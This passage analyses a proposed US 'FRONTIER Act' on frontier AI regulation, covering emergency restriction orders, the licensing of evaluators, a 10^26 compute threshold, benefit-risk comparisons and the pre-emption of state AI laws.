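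The FRONTIER Act would give officials a lot of room for abuse. Until the Secretary made a provisional order final, courts could review it only on constitutional grounds, so an official could stop a company's main product for up to 45 days on weak evidence. Anyone who wilfully disobeyed could face ten years in prison. But the Secretary would have to notify Congress within three days and give the developer all the information behind the order. The bill would also make this procedure the only way for the government, including the president, to restrict a model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. That would improve on June's improvised restrictions, although officials might get around it by citing another reason, such as trade policy.

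Delaying a new model can also harm people, such as patients who wait needlessly for a treatment the model would have helped researchers find sooner. Officials tend to underrate this harm because the public will blame them for a disaster they allowed but rarely for a cure that came late. The FRONTIER Act at least requires evaluators to compare a model's expected benefits with its catastrophic risks. But labs could use that comparison to justify large risks, since they can always describe enormous benefits, and the people who would enjoy those benefits may not be the ones exposed to the risk.

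The most serious problem with assigning a risk by rule may be that the assigned owner isn't competent to do the job. The Commerce Department would have 180 days to write rules for licensing evaluators. The largest labs would not need a licensed evaluator until a year after the government licensed the first one able to do the work. If it never licensed any, the duty would never begin. The government could raise the threshold of 10^26 computing operations by regulation but could not lower it, even though Anthropic's figures suggest that most of its 2026 models already fall below the threshold.

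Meanwhile, the bill would stop states from enforcing rules that impose "new substantive obligations" on AI developers in matters such as transparency, outside audits and incident reporting, with no delayed start date. It is unclear whether the phrase covers laws already in force. If it does, California could lose the power to enforce its framework requirement up to a year before the federal one applied. Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, judged an earlier version of the bill the best federal framework anyone had proposed, but thought that overriding state laws made it worse than nothing as written.

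A rule can give one body prime responsibility for a risk and still let others act on it. If only one body may act and it fails, there is no backup. A federal regulator with prime responsibility could work alongside states that are free to do more. Trahan proposed a change of this kind in November. According to Broadband Breakfast, her outline would override only state laws that protect people less than the federal law does, but she had not yet published the text of a new bill.
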